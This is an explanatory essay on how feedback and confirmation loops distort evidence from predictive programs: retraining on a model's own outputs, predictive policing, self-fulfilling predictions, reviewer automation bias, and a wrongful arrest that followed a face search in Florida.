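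Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis, and no real doctor acted on these predictions. The best remedy they tried was to exclude from the new training data every patient the program had predicted would die. This discards real deaths along with false ones, and it improved accuracy on these data even without a feedback loop, so it may work less well elsewhere. To exclude patients more selectively, a hospital would have to know whose care the predictions had influenced. In *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, published by IHPI, a health-policy institute at the University of Michigan, a researcher named Vaid urges health systems to start tracking those patients promptly.

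Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out conditions under which retraining a program on its own answers increases its errors only up to a limit. They imagined a photo-tagging program whose users post its tags online, where the developer later collects them as training data. If photographs of women in hospitals give no clue as to who is a doctor and who is a nurse, and 67 per cent of the existing tags are "nurse", a program that always gives the most likely answer will tag every new photograph "nurse". Once its tags have doubled the size of the collection, 83 per cent of all the tags will be "nurse". A program that gave the tag to a random two-thirds of the new photographs would leave the share at 67 per cent.

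Taori and Hashimoto call a training method *uniformly faithful* if the resulting program's answers have nearly the same bias as its training data, whatever those data are. Let δ be the largest difference between the two. If people add m new examples of their own in each round and the program adds k, the total increase in bias can never exceed

δ × (m + k) / m

In the long run, people supply m of every m + k examples and the program supplies k. The program's examples carry its extra bias, B, and people's carry none, so the average extra bias in the data is B × k/(m + k). Retraining can add at most δ to that average, so B can settle no higher than the level where B = B × k/(m + k) + δ, which gives B = δ(m + k)/m. If δ is 2 percentage points and people supply half the new examples, the bias can grow by at most 4 points. If they supply a tenth, the limit is 20 points, and if they supply none,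 there is no limit.

The bound holds only if people's labels keep following their original pattern, the mix of cases stays the same, and δ does not increase as the data accumulate. The simulated hospital was far from meeting these conditions. With a false positive rate of 20 per cent, its program wrongly predicted death for about 18 per cent of all patients, when only 10 per cent died. If the doctors accepted every prediction, no new record contradicted a false prediction.

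In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, an image classifier stayed stable, but a program that identified people's roles in photographs quickly became more gender-biased. Even a stable program preserves whatever bias people's labels had at the start, and stability can make it worse at individual cases. In the photo example, random tagging would get about 56 per cent of the photographs right, while always answering "nurse" would get 67 per cent right. A benefits agency could keep its fraud totals steady by flagging claimants at random in the right proportion, but it would be unfair to decide any particular claimant's case by chance.

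### The label as a guide to where people look

Evidence from a guided search is harder to discount because it is real. Suppose the benefits agency investigates only the 1,140 claimants it has flagged and correctly identifies the 160 fraudsters among them. Each finding rests on a new observation and has its own evidence root. But nobody investigates the 40 fraudsters the program missed, so the agency's files show that it caught every known fraudster, when it actually caught 80 per cent of all fraudsters.

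Police forces face this problem when they use records of past crime to decide where to patrol. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, distinguish between *reported incidents*, which residents bring to the police, and *discovered incidents*, which officers come across on patrol. Only discovered incidents depend on where the police go. Lum and Isaac (2016) had earlier used drug-crime records from Oakland, California, to simulate the effects of PredPol, a commercial program for allocating patrols. In the simulation, the program kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved well away from the estimated true rates.

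Ensign and colleagues explained this with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. One officer covers two districts, Red and Black, and each morning draws a ball from the urn to decide which to visit. She then puts the ball back, and if she discovered a crime that day, she adds another of the same colour. The balls represent the police records, and their proportions determine how likely she is to visit each district next.

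Suppose that the two districts have exactly the same amount of crime, and that an officer is equally likely to discover one on a visit to either. If the urn holds r red balls and b black ones, the next recorded crime will be in Red with probability r/(r + b). The crime rate cancels out because it is the same in both places. The expected share of red balls after that crime is

[r + r/(r + b)] / (r + b + 1) = r/(r + b)

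which is the share there was before. On average, then, the records never move back towards a half, however long the officer keeps patrolling. A district that got ahead by chance can expect to stay ahead.

Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each colour, and the first recorded crime happens to be in Red. The officer now goes to Red two days out of three, so the second recorded crime has a two-thirds chance of also being in Red, compared with a half if she had chosen her district each morning by tossing a fair coin. The early findings are largely luck, but they influence the long-run pattern most, because one more ball hardly changes the proportions in an urn that already holds a thousand.

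With this starting point, Red's long-run share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, so there is a one-in-five chance that one district will end up with more than 90 per cent of the patrols even though both have the same amount of crime. A longer history reduces the role of luck. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, the share will settle between about 29 and 71 per cent in 19 cases out of 20. But a longer history also preserves any existing imbalance. A force that began with 609 past incidents in one district and 379 in the other would keep sending about 62 per cent of its patrols to the first, even if crime in the two were equal.

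Ensign and colleagues proved that if an officer discovers crime on 10 per cent of visits to one district and 11 per cent of visits to the other, their model will eventually send virtually all the patrols to the second. This can take a very long time. The first district's count grows roughly as the 10/11th power of the second's, so if the two counts start equal, the second must grow about 31-billion-fold before the first district's share falls to a tenth. When the true rates are this close, early luck matters more in practice.

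Bigger differences between neighbourhoods affect the allocation sooner, particularly if the program discards old data. In a simulation with estimated rates of drug use in Oakland, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball in the urn a 1 per cent chance of being removed after every round. A fair allocation would have sent 56.7 per cent of patrols to the neighbourhood with the most recorded incidents and the rest to the neighbourhood with the second most. Over 1,000 simulated days, the first neighbourhood's share moved towards 100 per cent.

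Accurate reports from residents greatly reduce the distortion in the basic model. If reported and discovered incidents have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the leading Oakland neighbourhood about 60 per cent of the patrols instead of 56.7. But reporting rates vary widely by type of crime and by area, and the researchers acknowledge that their solutions may fail if reported and discovered incidents do not follow the true crime rates.

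In their correction for discovered incidents, an officer who discovers a crime draws a second ball and adds the new incident to the urn only if the two balls have different colours. If p is the share of red balls, she adds a red one with probability p × (Red's crime rate) × (1 − p), and a black one with probability (1 − p) × (Black's crime rate) × p. Both probabilities contain the factor p(1 − p), so the ratio of red to black additions equals the ratio of the crime rates and no longer depends on where she has been going.

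Suppose she spends 900 days in Red and 100 in Black, and discovers a crime on 10 per cent of days in each. She has 90 incidents from Red and 10 from Black. The correction keeps a tenth of Red's incidents and nine-tenths of Black's, which leaves about 9 from each. A force that did not want to discard data could instead divide each district's total by its share of the patrols, which gives 90/0.9 and 10/0.1, or 100 each. Either way, the police must record where they looked as well as what they found, and must keep visiting both districts, because no adjustment can show how much crime there is in a district that nobody visits.

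When Ensign and colleagues filtered the data entering PredPol in the same way, its simulated predictions began to vary around the correct share but remained noisy. The correction doesn't require access to the program's internal workings, so a police force could apply it to software it had bought.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a field trial in Los Angeles in which either an algorithm or human analysts, assigned at random each day, chose where police would patrol. The share of arrests for each racial or ethnic group did not differ significantly between the two conditions. More arrests took place in the locations the algorithm chose, but the excess disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the higher crime rate there. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol.

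The result is evidence against the idea that the algorithm made arrests more racially skewed than the analysts did. It leaves the urn model largely untested, because analysts also rely on past crime records and could have been subject to the same loop. The adjustment for crime rates also depends on how well those records measure crime.

Selected data can even produce the opposite of the expected bias. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) considers police who search pedestrians for contraband and, out of bias, search one group on weaker suspicion. A program then learns from the search results, without access to everything the officers saw, such as how a person behaved.

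Imagine two groups of 100 people who look identical in the records. In each, 20 people behave nervously and 10 of them carry contraband, while 80 behave calmly and 4 of them do. The true rate is 14 per cent in both groups. The police search only the nervous people in Group A but everyone in Group B. What the program concludes depends on how its developer uses the results:

| What the program learns to predict | Estimate for Group A | Estimate for Group B |
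|---|---|---|
| Contraband, from searched people only | 50% | 14% |
| Contraband, counting unsearched people as having none | 10% | 14% |
| Whether the police will search the person | 20% | 100% |

With the first method, the program greatly overestimates the risk in Group A, because the officers used a sign missing from the data to pick out the most likely carriers. It therefore favours Group B, the group the police were biased against. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. With either of the other methods, the program inherits the officers' bias. Reversal also requires the police to record search results honestly, and it would not occur if they planted evidence on one group or ignored it in another.

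This is compatible with the urn model, which resembles the second method. The urn counts discovered crimes without dividing by the number of patrols, so a district the officer does not visit looks like one without crime. The direction of selection's effect on bias depends on whether the developer treats unexamined cases as unknown or as negative.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A lender can make its own prediction come true, much as the benefits agency did by stopping a claimant's payments. It may predict that a borrower is likely to default and charge him a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. Pagan and colleagues give this as an example of an outcome loop. If he defaults, the default is real, but it is weak evidence for the original prediction because the higher rate might have caused a more reliable borrower to default too.

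Merely telling people their score can have a similar effect. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, tested this with 566 online participants who played the borrower in an investment game. An investor could keep 10 units of money or hand them over, in which case the borrower received 30 and could return any amount. A machine-learning program used each borrower's questionnaire answers to predict whether they would return more than 10. Before seeing their own prediction, borrowers chose how much they would return under each of the two possible predictions.

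Borrowers who knew of no prediction returned 12.15 units on average. If the program predicted that they would return more than 10 and the investor knew it, they returned 13.45. If it predicted 10 or less and the investor had handed over the money anyway, they returned 9.13. A negative prediction therefore moved the average below the program's threshold of 10.

To separate the reasons, Bauer and Gill told another group that the investor had not seen the prediction. A positive prediction had almost the same effect as before, but a negative one lowered the average only to 10.45. The researchers suggest that borrowers used the prediction to judge what others expected of them. When the investor had ignored a negative prediction, some borrowers may also have used this as an excuse to keep more, reasoning that he did not expect much back.

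The shift was largest for people whom the program had apparently misjudged. Borrowers whose questionnaire answers suggested that they usually return favours cut their repayments from 13.73 units to 9.49 when the program predicted the opposite. Those who seemed less inclined to return favours raised theirs from 9.41 to 12.46 after a mistaken positive prediction. Each unit was worth only ten cents, and the questionnaire was an imperfect guide to character, so the effect may differ in size for loans or jobs. But the experiment does show that disclosing a wrong prediction can make it come true.

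In medicine, the same problem can hide harm to patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a program to predict which patients will live at least six months and gives radiotherapy only to them. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so they no longer receive it. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds the treatment from the patients it would help most.

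Some invented figures show why the hospital might take this for a success. Suppose it has 100 patients with each type of tumour and used to give them all radiotherapy. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without it. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months with it and 20 without it. After the hospital adopts the program, 20 more patients die within six months. Yet the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart, which makes survival easier to predict from tumour type.

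The paper proves that this can happen in a simple setting, with two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. If the treatment helps both groups and the hospital reserves it for the group with the better prognosis, the AUC will stay the same or rise. The program harms the group with the worse prognosis if the hospital used to treat everyone, and helps the other group if the hospital used to treat no one. A rising AUC therefore doesn't show whether patients are better off unless one also knows how the hospital treated them before.

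A program's AUC can fall because doctors use its predictions well. If no patients were getting an effective drug, and doctors start giving it to those with the highest predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients will have one, and the program will look less accurate. A hospital that judged the program only by its accuracy might withdraw it.

A check of the program's *calibration*, which compares predicted probabilities with actual frequencies, would show that something had changed in the radiotherapy example, because the program predicted that 40 per cent of patients with fast-growing tumours would live six months and only 20 per cent did. But a program that helped doctors prevent heart attacks would also become miscalibrated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in their setting, a program that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes and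 is useless for deciding treatment. To find out whether a program helps, the hospital has to compare patients' outcomes with and without it, preferably in a randomised trial.

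## How human reviewers and witnesses repeat the machine's answer

Many organisations have a person check a program's answer before acting on it. The check is most useful when the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the program's, and two common practices make that less likely. One is to tell her the program's answer before she forms her own. The other is to show her only the material the program picked out, which can lead her to the same answer even if she has never heard of the program.

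Suppose the benefits agency sends its 1,140 flagged claims to a second officer who is as accurate as the program. If she doesn't know about the flags and her errors are unrelated to the program's, her review is as informative as a second independent program's, and 57 per cent of the people she confirms (128 of 226) will be guilty. Now suppose every file has the word "flagged" at the top, which leads her to read ordinary cash deposits as suspicious. She confirms 144 of the 160 fraudsters but also 490 of the 980 honest claimants, so 23 per cent of the people she confirms are guilty. She may well think the review a success because she caught more fraudsters, but her agreement with the program is much weaker evidence of guilt.

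Even if the agency removes the word "flagged", the reviewer's judgment may still depend on the program's result. If the agency sends her only the transactions that raised a claimant's score, she will see the undeclared bank account but not the letter in his file showing that the account is his father's. She will then suspect him because of the same evidence the program used, and can truthfully say that nobody told her the program had flagged him.

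### Why a face search weakens a photo line-up

A face-search program turns each face into a set of numbers and compares the numbers for a suspect's picture with those for every face on file. It returns a list of the closest matches, each with a similarity score. A score of 93 per cent does not mean a 93 per cent chance that the pictures show the same person. If the culprit's photograph is not in the database, everyone on the list is innocent, and the larger the database, the more closely some of them will resemble him.

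An officer then chooses a candidate from the list and puts his photograph in a line-up, usually with five "fillers", people known to be innocent. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in a Florida lawsuit over one such arrest, points out that the program chose the candidate because he looks like the culprit, while police choose the fillers because they look like the candidate. An innocent candidate will therefore usually resemble the culprit more than any of the fillers do.

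Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose a witness views a six-person line-up. She picks the culprit 60 per cent of the time when he is in it, and picks somebody 60 per cent of the time when he is not. If police suspected an innocent man because his car was near the scene, and the fillers fit her description equally well, one-sixth of her mistaken picks will fall on him, so she will pick him 10 per cent of the time. Her choice of the suspect then has a likelihood ratio of 60/10, or 6. If a face search found the innocent man instead, and two-thirds of her mistaken picks fall on him because he resembles the culprit, she will pick him 40 per cent of the time. The ratio is then 60/40, or 1.5.

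If the search alone left a 20 per cent chance that police had the right man, the witness's choice would raise that chance to 27 per cent. A detective who gave her choice the same weight as one from any other line-up would think the chance had risen to 60 per cent.

The witness has her own memory of the culprit and, unlike a copied database entry, can reject the lookalike, so the ACLU slightly overstates the problem when it argues that her choice "merely repeats" the match. Her choice has no value as evidence only if she cannot tell the two men apart. *Witness-Washing Facial Recognition Technology*, by the legal scholar Rouse, gives an example of this from a case that involved no software. Richard Jones spent nearly two decades in prison in the United States for an armed robbery. A court vacated his conviction after the witness who had identified him saw his photograph beside one of another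 man, Richard Amos, and acknowledged being unable to tell them apart.

Police could in principle restore some of the line-up's value by running the same picture against photographs of people who could not have committed the crime, and using the closest matches as fillers. An innocent candidate would then no longer stand out. But the witness's task would also be harder, and the witness might pick the real culprit less often.

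### The arrest of Robert Dillon

Robert Dillon, whose complaint about a list of possible matches came up earlier, was a self-employed crab fisherman in Fort Myers, Florida. In August 2024 a sheriff's deputy arrested him for allegedly trying to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. The ACLU of Florida's *Complaint* (2026) began his lawsuit in June of that year, and his lawyers amended it in July. The following account of the investigation comes from his lawyers and gives only their side of the dispute.

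Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in the restaurant repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. She called her mother, and he left. The next day an officer viewed the security footage and photographed the screen with his phone. In the photographs, the man's face is turned away from the camera and partly in shadow. On 9 November the lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, interviewed the restaurant's manager, who had been on duty that night. She had been too busy to catch everything the man said to the girl, but she had seen him there several times before and called him a "regular customer".

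O'Connell sent pictures of the man to neighbouring police forces, and Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through a face search. According to O'Connell's notes, Walters reported that the man was "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The ACLU alleges that Walters did not warn O'Connell that this was only a lead, or tell him how many other candidates the search had returned and how they had scored.

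O'Connell phoned Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon remembers the officer saying that he was looking at Dillon's mugshot and the footage, and was convinced that Dillon was the man. If so, O'Connell had already made his own identification, but he made it knowing the program's result. Dillon replied that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose.

On 10 January 2024 another officer showed the manager six photographs, one at a time and then all together. She chose Dillon's and wrote that she was 100 per cent sure. A witness who sees all the photographs at once can choose whichever looks most like the man she remembers, which makes her especially likely to pick a lookalike. Two days later, an analyst searched the county's licence-plate cameras and found no sign of either of Dillon's vehicles around the date of the crime.

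The investigation then lay dormant for six months. O'Connell applied for a warrant on 31 July, and a judge signed it the next day. To grant one, a judge must find probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime. The ACLU's account of what police knew, and what O'Connell put in his application, can be set out as follows:

| Evidence | Date police obtained it | Did it depend on the face search? | In the warrant application? |
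|---|---|---|---|
| Manager calls the man a regular customer | 9 November 2023 | No | No |
| "93% match" with Dillon | 15 December | It was the search result | Yes |
| Dillon denies it and describes his scar | 15 December | No | No |
| Manager picks Dillon's photograph | 10 January 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Cameras find neither of his vehicles | 12 January | No | No |

If the allegations are right, both items that identified Dillon came from the search, and O'Connell left out everything that could have tested it. Some of the omitted evidence was weak, since a guilty man would probably have denied the crime too, and Dillon could have travelled in someone else's car. But the manager's first statement was strong evidence against the match, because a man who lives five hours' drive away is unlikely to be a regular customer. She made that statement five weeks before Walters reported a match, so the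 match cannot have influenced it. She later contradicted it by choosing Dillon's photograph, and the judge learned only of that choice.

O'Connell's application described the man she chose as "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology". A judge reading this could easily count two identifications that agreed. Police could also have sought evidence that did not depend on the search. The man in the footage collected his food without ordering at the counter, so he had probably ordered through an app linked to a phone number or a payment card. The ACLU believes police never asked McDonald's for those records, or for footage of the regular customer's earlier visits.

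Accounts differ on how many witnesses identified Dillon in the line-up. Action News Jax's *AI, Wrong Guy*, an investigation by a Jacksonville television station, cites a police report stating that officers showed the photographs to two witnesses and that both identified him. Both versions of the complaint describe one witness, the manager, as does the Florida public broadcaster WUSF. One is more likely, because Dillon's lawyers give the date and place of the line-up, name the officer who ran it and quote the manager's statement. They also allege that police never showed the girl any photographs. The lawyers have an interest in making the evidence look weak, but the police could easily disprove a false count by producing the second statement. Somebody may have counted the manager's choice and Walters's match as two identifications, although nothing in the published accounts confirms this.

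Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October 2024, after Dillon's lawyer showed that Dillon had been at work on the day of the crime, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026). This was 59 days after the arrest, though the figure in the complaint is 69.

The defendants have said little in public about the facts. After Dillon had been cleared, Jacksonville Beach police told Action News Jax that their investigation was still open and that the state attorney's office alone decides whether to proceed with a warrant, but declined to comment further. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said that if an officer offered a face-search hit as probable cause, he would "probably kick you out of my office", but that he could not speak to the Jacksonville Beach investigation. After Dillon sued, the sheriff's office declined to comment because of the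 litigation.

The original complaint also named the sheriff of Pinellas County, whose office runs a face-search system used across Florida. In WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool*, the office calls the claim that it failed to train officers "patently false", says that search results "are never matches", and blames the officer who decided there was probable cause. The amended complaint drops the Pinellas sheriff and no longer names the program Walters used. Without knowing the program, nobody outside the sheriff's office can work out what its 93 per cent measured.

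Dillon's lawyers count fifteen publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a mistaken face search, and say that in more than half of them a witness picked the innocent person from a set of photographs. One of these arrests involved the same sheriff's office. According to the ACLU, the office ran a face search in a car-theft case, described Jalil Richardson of North Carolina as an "85% match", and took only one more step, showing the victim a line-up. Richardson spent nearly three months in jail. Action News Jax's *Southwest Florida man sues Jacksonville police after AI-error leads to arrest* reports that he was released after his lawyer produced timesheets showing that he was at work at the time of the crime.

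These fifteen cases show that a line-up can fail to catch a false match, but not how often. Cases in which the witness rejected an innocent candidate and the police moved on seldom become public, so nobody has a comparable list of them.

### Witness-washing

The warrant in Dillon's case mentioned the face search, but Rouse argues in a 2025 Denver Law Review article that prosecutors usually leave it out. In what he calls witness-washing, police feed an algorithm's result into a human decision and then present the outcome as purely human. Typically, an officer finds a candidate with a face search and a witness picks him from a line-up, but the court hears only about the witness.

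This error differs from the one in Dillon's warrant. A judge who reads about both the match and the line-up may count them as two pieces of evidence when together they amount to little more than one, while a juror who hears only about the line-up gives it too much weight. In the invented example, the juror would treat the witness's choice as having a likelihood ratio of 6 when it is really 1.5. He could not correct the figure because he would not know that a program had chosen the suspect for his looks. The witness's confidence would not help the juror either, since a close lookalike may well make her more confident.

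Rouse is mainly concerned that this lets face searches avoid the scrutiny courts give scientific evidence. A party who wants to use scientific evidence in an American court normally has to call an expert, whom the other side can question about the method and its error rate. An ordinary witness describes what she saw, and her testimony doesn't need that scrutiny. If the face search reaches the court only through her testimony, nobody has to show that the program works. Rouse found that American appellate courts had examined the technology in only three decisions in the 24 years since police began using it, and that none of them had assessed its reliability. In one, a Maryland court reasoned that reliability "does not matter" because the search only guides the investigator and is not evidence.

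The Maryland court's reasoning would be sound if the lead and the later evidence were independent. For example, a detective may act on an unreliable anonymous tip and then find the stolen goods in the suspect's garage. The tip's errors don't affect what is in the garage. But the search influences who is in a line-up, and an error in the search makes the witness more likely to choose the wrong person.

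It is harder to judge how common witness-washing is. Rouse estimates that police use face searches in "tens or hundreds of thousands" of investigations a year, and the width of that range shows how little is known. Many of those searches will not lead to a prosecution, so the number of prosecutions that rest on a concealed search must be smaller. He also points out that a face search could help the defence. A list of other people who look like the culprit is a reason to doubt an eyewitness, and Jones found his lookalike only because fellow prisoners happened to mention the man.

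### Rules on line-ups after a face search

Many police forces have rules against relying on a face search alone, but these may not prevent the problem. Jacksonville Beach's policy describes results as "strictly investigative leads" and requires the force to make its own "identity determination" before acting on one. The ACLU argues that an officer could reasonably read this as an instruction to hold a line-up. If so, O'Connell complied with the policy by producing line-up evidence, which cannot test a face-search match.

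Detroit has adopted a more specific rule. Its police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a false face-search match and a photo line-up, and the city settled his lawsuit for $300,000 in June 2024. The settlement bars officers from arresting someone based only on a face search, or on a face search followed by a line-up. Officers also may not hold a line-up after a face search unless they have independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. The city agreed to train its officers and to review cases since 2017 in which police used a face search to get an arrest warrant. According to the ACLU, Indiana also prohibits arrests based only on a face search and a line-up.

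Banning the line-up protects people better than banning the arrest. A witness who has picked a man's photograph may remember his face in place of the culprit's, and no later procedure can undo that. An officer who sees the witness pick him is also likely to view the rest of the evidence differently. If Detroit's rule had applied to Dillon, police would have needed some other link between him and the restaurant before showing anyone his picture, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they had one.

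The rule's effect depends on what police accept as independent evidence. According to the ACLU, police wrongfully arrested two men, one in New Jersey in 2019 and one in Maryland in 2022, after an officer, rather than a line-up witness, confirmed the false match by eye. Like a line-up witness, an officer who compares a suspect's licence photograph with the footage is judging a face that the program selected for its resemblance to the person filmed. A rule that covers only line-ups would not apply to the officer's comparison.

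Known wrongful arrests of this kind are too rare for arrest figures to show soon whether Detroit's rule works. The city had three that are publicly known between July 2019 and February 2023, slightly less than one a year. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, there would be about a one in five chance of two years without another. Auditors could learn more, and sooner, by taking each warrant that mentions a face search and checking what else linked the suspect to the crime.

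### Experiments with reviewers who see the answer

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar the faces in a series of pairs were. Some first saw a decision they believed a computer had made about whether the pair showed the same person, others saw one they believed a human had made, and the rest saw none. The decisions moved volunteers' ratings by a full step on the response scale. The source they believed in made no difference to this, although they said they trusted human identifications less.

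The volunteers still looked at the faces, and they were as good at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones with the earlier decisions as without them. But the earlier decisions changed how much resemblance they required before calling two faces the same person. This matters for confirmation loops because a reviewer who knows that a program has wrongly declared a match will accept a weaker resemblance than she otherwise would, so her false matches will tend to involve the same people as the program's. An organisation that measured only her overall skill could miss this problem completely.

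What professionals are told about a case can also change their judgment. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, tested five experienced fingerprint examiners. Each received a pair of prints that he or she had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. The examiners did not know this and were told that the prints were the ones the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Three now said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one again declared a match.

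Five people make a very small sample, and the cue was unusually strong. The experiment also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how often examiners change their minds anyway. Dror and Charlton's follow-up, *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006), included one. Six examiners re-examined prints from their own past cases, sometimes with a misleading detail such as a suspect's confession. They reversed 4 of 24 decisions with such a detail and 2 of 24 without one, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The two experiments show that context can sway an expert, but they don't show that it usually does.

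A larger study, *The Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012), tested how a computer's ranking affects fingerprint examiners. Fingerprint databases, like face searches, return a list of candidates for an examiner to compare. Dror and colleagues gave 23 examiners 3,680 such lists as part of their normal work and varied where the true match appeared. The examiners were more likely to make a false identification near the top of a list, sometimes when the true match was further down. The order of the candidates influenced them even without a verdict from the program.

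Radiologists showed a much larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time, and the most experienced 82 per cent. When it was wrong, the figures fell to about 20 and 45 per cent, so even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong.

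### When reviewers correct the machine

In other research, reviewers did catch a program's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate with the help of a program that scores each family's risk. For a time, a technical fault made the program miscalculate some of its inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. The researchers later worked out the correct scores and found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

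The study is better evidence about practice than a test with volunteers because it examined real decisions by people who did the work every day. However, the researchers defined a wrong score as one that differed from what the program would have produced without the fault, so they did not test whether staff could catch mistakes the program made when it was working properly. Such mistakes may be harder to spot because they need not conflict with anything in the family's records.

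Levy and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, asked 18 clinicians to mark the medical concepts in patients' notes and assign each one a standard code. When a program only recommended codes for passages the clinicians had chosen, they generally learned when to trust it and when to use their own judgement. But when the program filled in the annotations beforehand, the same clinicians accepted some passages it should not have marked and added fewer annotations of their own.

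The second arrangement is like that of the officer who receives only the suspicious transactions. A reviewer can see a wrong code and change it, but to notice a missing annotation she has to read the whole note without relying on the program. An organisation that judged its reviewers by how many of the program's suggestions they corrected would not detect the missing annotations.

Reviewers corrected the machine in some studies and followed it in others. The better explanation is whether they had something to check its answer against, not whether they were experts, since the radiologists and the fingerprint examiners were experts too. The hotline staff had heard the caller and could look up the family's history, so they could see that something was wrong if a family with a long record of referrals had a low score. Howard's volunteers had only two photographs and another party's opinion of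 them. The radiologists had only the mammogram, and had to decide what a doubtful shadow meant. In both cases, the suggestion was about the very point that the evidence did not settle.

This comparison is only suggestive, because the studies also differed in their tasks, in the stakes and in how often the machine was wrong. To test the explanation, researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same faces and the same false matches, and give one group an unrelated fact about each case, such as where the person lived. If the explanation is right, that group should reject many more of the false matches. (Asking reviewers to record their own answer before they see the machine's would remove the influence of the label, but not of the program's choice of material.)

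Separate information helps only if the reviewer uses it. According to the ACLU, O'Connell was as well placed as the hotline staff to check the program's answer, since he knew where Dillon lived and that the culprit was a regular customer, but he applied for the warrant anyway. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval for some decisions to go against the program, while the ACLU believes Jacksonville Beach had no procedure requiring a supervisor to review a warrant application that relied on a program's answer.

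## What repeated reports are worth as evidence

A copied fraud flag adds no evidence to the original. A report from a second officer who knows about the flag adds some, but less than a report from an independent source would. Probability theory provides a way to measure how much less, starting with a limit on what any number of reports can reveal if they all come from the same evidence.

Let Θ (the Greek letter theta) be the truth about a claimant, E the evidence somebody originally collected about him, and Y every flag, letter and summary that people or programs later produce from E alone. Then

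I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E)

I(Θ; E) is the mutual information between the truth, Θ, and the evidence, E. It is the amount by which learning E reduces uncertainty about Θ, on average. The formula, known as the data-processing inequality, means that a reader cannot learn more about the claimant from all the flags, letters and summaries together than from the evidence behind them.

By the benefits agency's figures, knowing a claimant's score band would remove about 36 per cent of the uncertainty about whether he is committing fraud, using entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty. Knowing only whether the program flagged him removes about 27 per cent, because the flag hides the differences between the bands. If the housing office copies the flag and a caseworker paraphrases the copy, the figure stays at 27 per cent or falls.

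Later reports can still be useful within this limit, as *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* points out, because a second reading of a document may bring out something the first reader missed. The limit also applies only to reports made from E alone. A language model paraphrasing a file may add outside evidence by correcting the file with something it learned in training, and so may a caseworker who happens to know that the claimant's father has an account at the same bank.

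The same measure defines corroboration exactly. If R is the set of reports a reader has already counted and Z is a new report, then Z is worth I(Θ; Z | R), which is how much Z further reduces uncertainty about Θ for someone who already knows R. If Z is a copy of a report in R, this value is zero.

### When two reports agree

Two matching reports may not show whether the second is a copy of the first. Suppose a source judges 100 true claims and 100 false ones and gets 70 per cent of each right, so that it endorses 70 true claims and 30 false ones. A second report that copies the first endorses the same 100 claims, of which 70 per cent are true. If the second report instead comes from an equally accurate, independent source, both sources will endorse 49 of the true claims and 9 of the false ones, so 84.5 per cent of the claims they both endorse (49 of 58) are true.

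Two endorsements of a claim look the same to a reader whether they are independent or copies, so any probability he gives will be wrong in at least one case. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* proves that no rule based only on the reports can avoid this, even if the reader knows how accurate the sources are. The probability that minimises the larger error is 77.2 per cent, which is about 7 points too high for copies and 7 points too low for independent reports. Choosing an answer at random does no better on average.

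If the reader starts out thinking copying and independence are equally likely, he should put the chance that the claim is true at 75 per cent. That is a reasonable estimate given what he knows, but someone who knew where the reports came from would say 70 per cent if one was copied from the other, or 84.5 per cent if they were independent. The estimate is below the midpoint of those two figures because agreement is itself a sign of copying, since copies always agree while these two sources, if independent, would agree on only 58 per cent of claims. Similar wording may also be a sign of copying, although two people who saw the same accident may describe it in much the same words, and a copyist can rephrase.

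### Many readings of one source

Often several people or programs examine the same document and each makes some mistakes of their own. Suppose the benefits agency wants to know a claimant's monthly income and gives his bank statement to several caseworkers. The statement is an imperfect guide because it may cover an unusual month or leave out cash. Each caseworker may also misread some of the entries. Each report is therefore the sum of three things:

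report = true income + error in the statement + caseworker's own error

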